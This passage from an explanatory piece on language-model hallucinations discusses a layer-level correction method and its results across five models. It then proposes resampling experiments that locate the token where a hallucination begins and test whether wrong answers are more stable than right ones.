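Jeong and colleagues also used the signal to correct answers. Their method finds the most suspicious token and layer, returns to that token, limits the size of the movement at that layer, and has the model rewrite the rest. For Llama 3 on question answering, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 15.1% to 7.7%. Trying again without any intervention lowered it to 10.8%, so more than half of the improvement came from the new attempt alone. Limiting the movement at a random layer lowered it to 10.5%. The researchers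 applied the method only to answers already labelled as hallucinated, so they did not measure whether it would also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

If an unlucky choice of word were the only cause of these errors, each attempt would be independent, and a second attempt should correct about 85% of Llama 3's wrong answers, but it corrected only 28%. Across the five models, second attempts corrected between 6% and 34% of errors in question answering but never more than 4% in summaries. Most of the errors came back, so the prompt, or the part of the answer that the model kept, must make them likely. The new attempts may have involved little randomness, which would also make errors recur. That alone wouldn't explain why summaries were harder to correct than answers to questions, though this could be because a summary gives the model more opportunities to make another mistake.

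### Locating the first mistake

The best evidence that different failures develop differently comes from running the same prompt repeatedly. Prompts with false premises often produce both correct and hallucinated completions, while many prompts with invented names produce a hallucination every time. These observations don't depend on the idea of basins, but the claims that layers trap activations and that a wrong answer is more stable than a right one do, and experiments so far don't support those claims.

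Researchers could locate the start of a hallucination without a theory of basins by stopping an answer after each token, having the model finish it many times from that point, and recording the share of correct endings. For Myanmar's capital, the share is 15% before the model names a city. It should fall to nearly zero after "Yangon" and rise to nearly 100% after "Naypyidaw". For many invented names, the share would be close to zero from the start. In snowballing, it would drop at the wrong verdict and stay low through the false justification that follows.

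Such a curve would also show where to look for an internal cause. If the share is low before the model writes anything, the relevant activations are at the prompt. If it starts high and drops at one token, researchers could compare the activations just before that token with those in other prompts where the model is equally likely to go wrong. A probe that works only after the drop may be detecting an error already in the text.

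A fair test of whether hallucinations are harder to leave than correct answers would use prompts that produce both equally often, as the Amazon prompt did, with ten completions of each. Restarting the answer would then turn correct runs into hallucinations as often as the reverse, so any remaining asymmetry would have to come from the activations. Researchers would shift the activations in both kinds of run by the same amount, leave the words already written unchanged, and measure how quickly each run returns to its original path. They would repeat this with shifts of several sizes.
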